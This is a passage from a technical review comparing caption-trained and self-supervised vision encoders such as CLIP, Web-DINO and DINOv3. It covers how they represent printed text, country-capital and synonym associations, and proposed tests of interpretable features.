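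| Encoder | Share of the images used | Score on text and charts |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 36.1 |
| Web-DINO | 100% | 26.8 |
| Web-DINO, pictures with any text | 50.3% | 33.2 |
| Web-DINO, charts, tables and documents | 1.3% | 40.4 |

An encoder trained without captions can therefore learn to represent writing if its training images contain enough of it. This weakens the contrast Goh and colleagues drew between CLIP and Inception v1, because Inception v1 was trained on ImageNet, which contains few pictures of text. But language still influenced the selection of images, because the program that chose them had learned from text.

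Web-DINO also came to resemble language models more closely. Fan and colleagues measured how well the encoder's arrangement of pictures from Wikipedia matched a language model's arrangement of their captions. The match improved when they trained the encoder on MetaCLIP's images instead of DINOv2's, and again when they trained it for longer. Making the encoder larger helped only slightly. The language models were not trained on images, so the resemblance must come from some structure that pictures and text share.

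These results don't show how easy Web-DINO's features are to name. As with the rotated layer of AlexNet, a rotation could make an encoder's neurons much harder to interpret without losing any information. The small network that connects the encoder to the language model could undo the rotation, so the benchmark scores might not change.

### Written words in an encoder trained without captions

Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, tested whether 14 encoders place written words near other words with related meanings. This is closer to the abstractions that researchers have attributed to training with text. The encoders included four sizes of DINOv3, three of DINOv2, Web-DINO with 1 billion weights, CLIP, SigLIP2 and an untrained vision transformer.

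The researchers printed 1,481 words and names and 80 invented words on the same 96 photographs. For each printed word they also made a control image, in which a scrambled patch replaced the letters. If $f$ is the encoder, $x_s\oplus w$ is photograph $s$ with word $w$ on it and $x_s\oplus\tilde w_s$ is the control, the word's vector before centring is

$$\hat\tau_w=\frac{1}{96}\sum_{s=1}^{96}\big[f(x_s\oplus w)-f(x_s\oplus\tilde w_s)\big].$$

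They then subtracted the average of these vectors over the whole vocabulary. This removes the part that all the words share, so anisotropy is much less of a concern here than in Liu and colleagues' letter test.

For 60 countries, the researchers checked whether the capital was among the ten nearest words, and they did the same for 150 words and their synonyms. In a separate test, they compared the vectors of 200 printed category names with the average vectors of photographs from 1,000 ImageNet categories, and checked whether the right category was among the ten nearest.

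| Encoder | Capital | Synonym | Matching photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-7B | 60% | 10% | 33% |
| DINOv3-H | 60% | 6% | 65% |
| DINOv3-B | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| DINOv2-G | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Web-DINO-1B | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| CLIP-B | 55% | 20% | 86% |
| SigLIP2-B | 18% | 6% | 63% |
| Untrained ViT-B | 2% | 1% | 1% |

The two largest DINOv3 models match CLIP at linking countries to their capitals, although they never saw a caption. DINOv3-H also connects many printed words with photographs of the things they name, the kind of connection that made CLIP's Spider-Man neuron remarkable. Text in the photographs doesn't explain this connection, because removing the photographs that contained text barely changed the average similarity between names and photographs (from 0.234 to 0.230). Similar spelling is unlikely to explain the results on capitals, since "Germany" and "Berlin" share few letters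 and the untrained encoder found almost no capitals.

An encoder can therefore learn associations between countries and their capitals without captions, though it may still need words in the images. Instagram posts often contain writing, and an encoder can learn to associate two names that appear in the same picture. Gjølbye and colleagues say they can't yet tell whether the associations come from this writing or from what surrounds it. If they come from the writing, the self-supervised encoder has in effect learned from language in the form of pixels.

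The comparison doesn't match the encoders' training, and their difference in size is a serious problem. DINOv3-H and DINOv3-7B are much larger than the CLIP model. DINOv3-B is about the same size as CLIP-B but found no capitals, while CLIP found 55%. Colin and colleagues tested a DINOv3 of this smaller size, so there is no reason to expect that encoder to have the same word associations as the larger ones. Size alone isn't enough, however, since neither Web-DINO-1B nor DINOv2-G, which has over a billion weights, did better than the untrained encoder.

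Gjølbye and colleagues also compared ten self-supervised encoders before and after training them further to match COCO photographs to their captions, leaving out photographs with visible writing. When they measured each word's vector from only four photographs, the share of synonyms that DINOv3-H found rose from about 2% to 11%, or to 8% with spoken captions instead. The other nine encoders hardly changed, which suggests that captions mainly strengthened associations that DINOv3-H already had.

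The same training made DINOv3-H worse at finding capitals. COCO's captions leave out proper names, so training on them does nothing to preserve what an encoder has learned about countries. This supports the idea that the effect of text depends on the words in the captions.

### The missing test of individual features

A literature search found no study that scores the neurons or SAE features of both language-supervised and self-supervised encoders trained on the same images. Such a study may exist, but the closest ones found each lack part of the comparison.

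Zhou and colleagues did not compare their captioning network with a self-supervised counterpart, Dai and colleagues varied labels instead of text, and Crabbé and colleagues compared their ImageNet-trained CLIP models only with label-supervised encoders. *LatentLens* (2026) trained the connections between several vision encoders and language models in the same way, but the encoders, including DINOv2, were released models trained on different data.

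Most of the encoders needed for a better test already exist. Liu and colleagues published the code for their matched pair, and Fan and colleagues planned to release their self-supervised models. Pach and colleagues scored SAE features from an encoder called WebSSL, which is also the name of Fan and colleagues' model family, but compared it with OpenAI's CLIP rather than a CLIP trained on the MetaCLIP images.

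Researchers could train several SAEs with different random seeds on each encoder of a matched pair, using the same number of features and the same kind of vector. They could then repeat the clicking and description tasks on both. The probing images should come from outside ImageNet and show countries and events as well as objects. Researchers could also add a third encoder to the comparison, trained on the same images with category labels. The hard part would be labeling millions of web images without a model that has itself learned from text.
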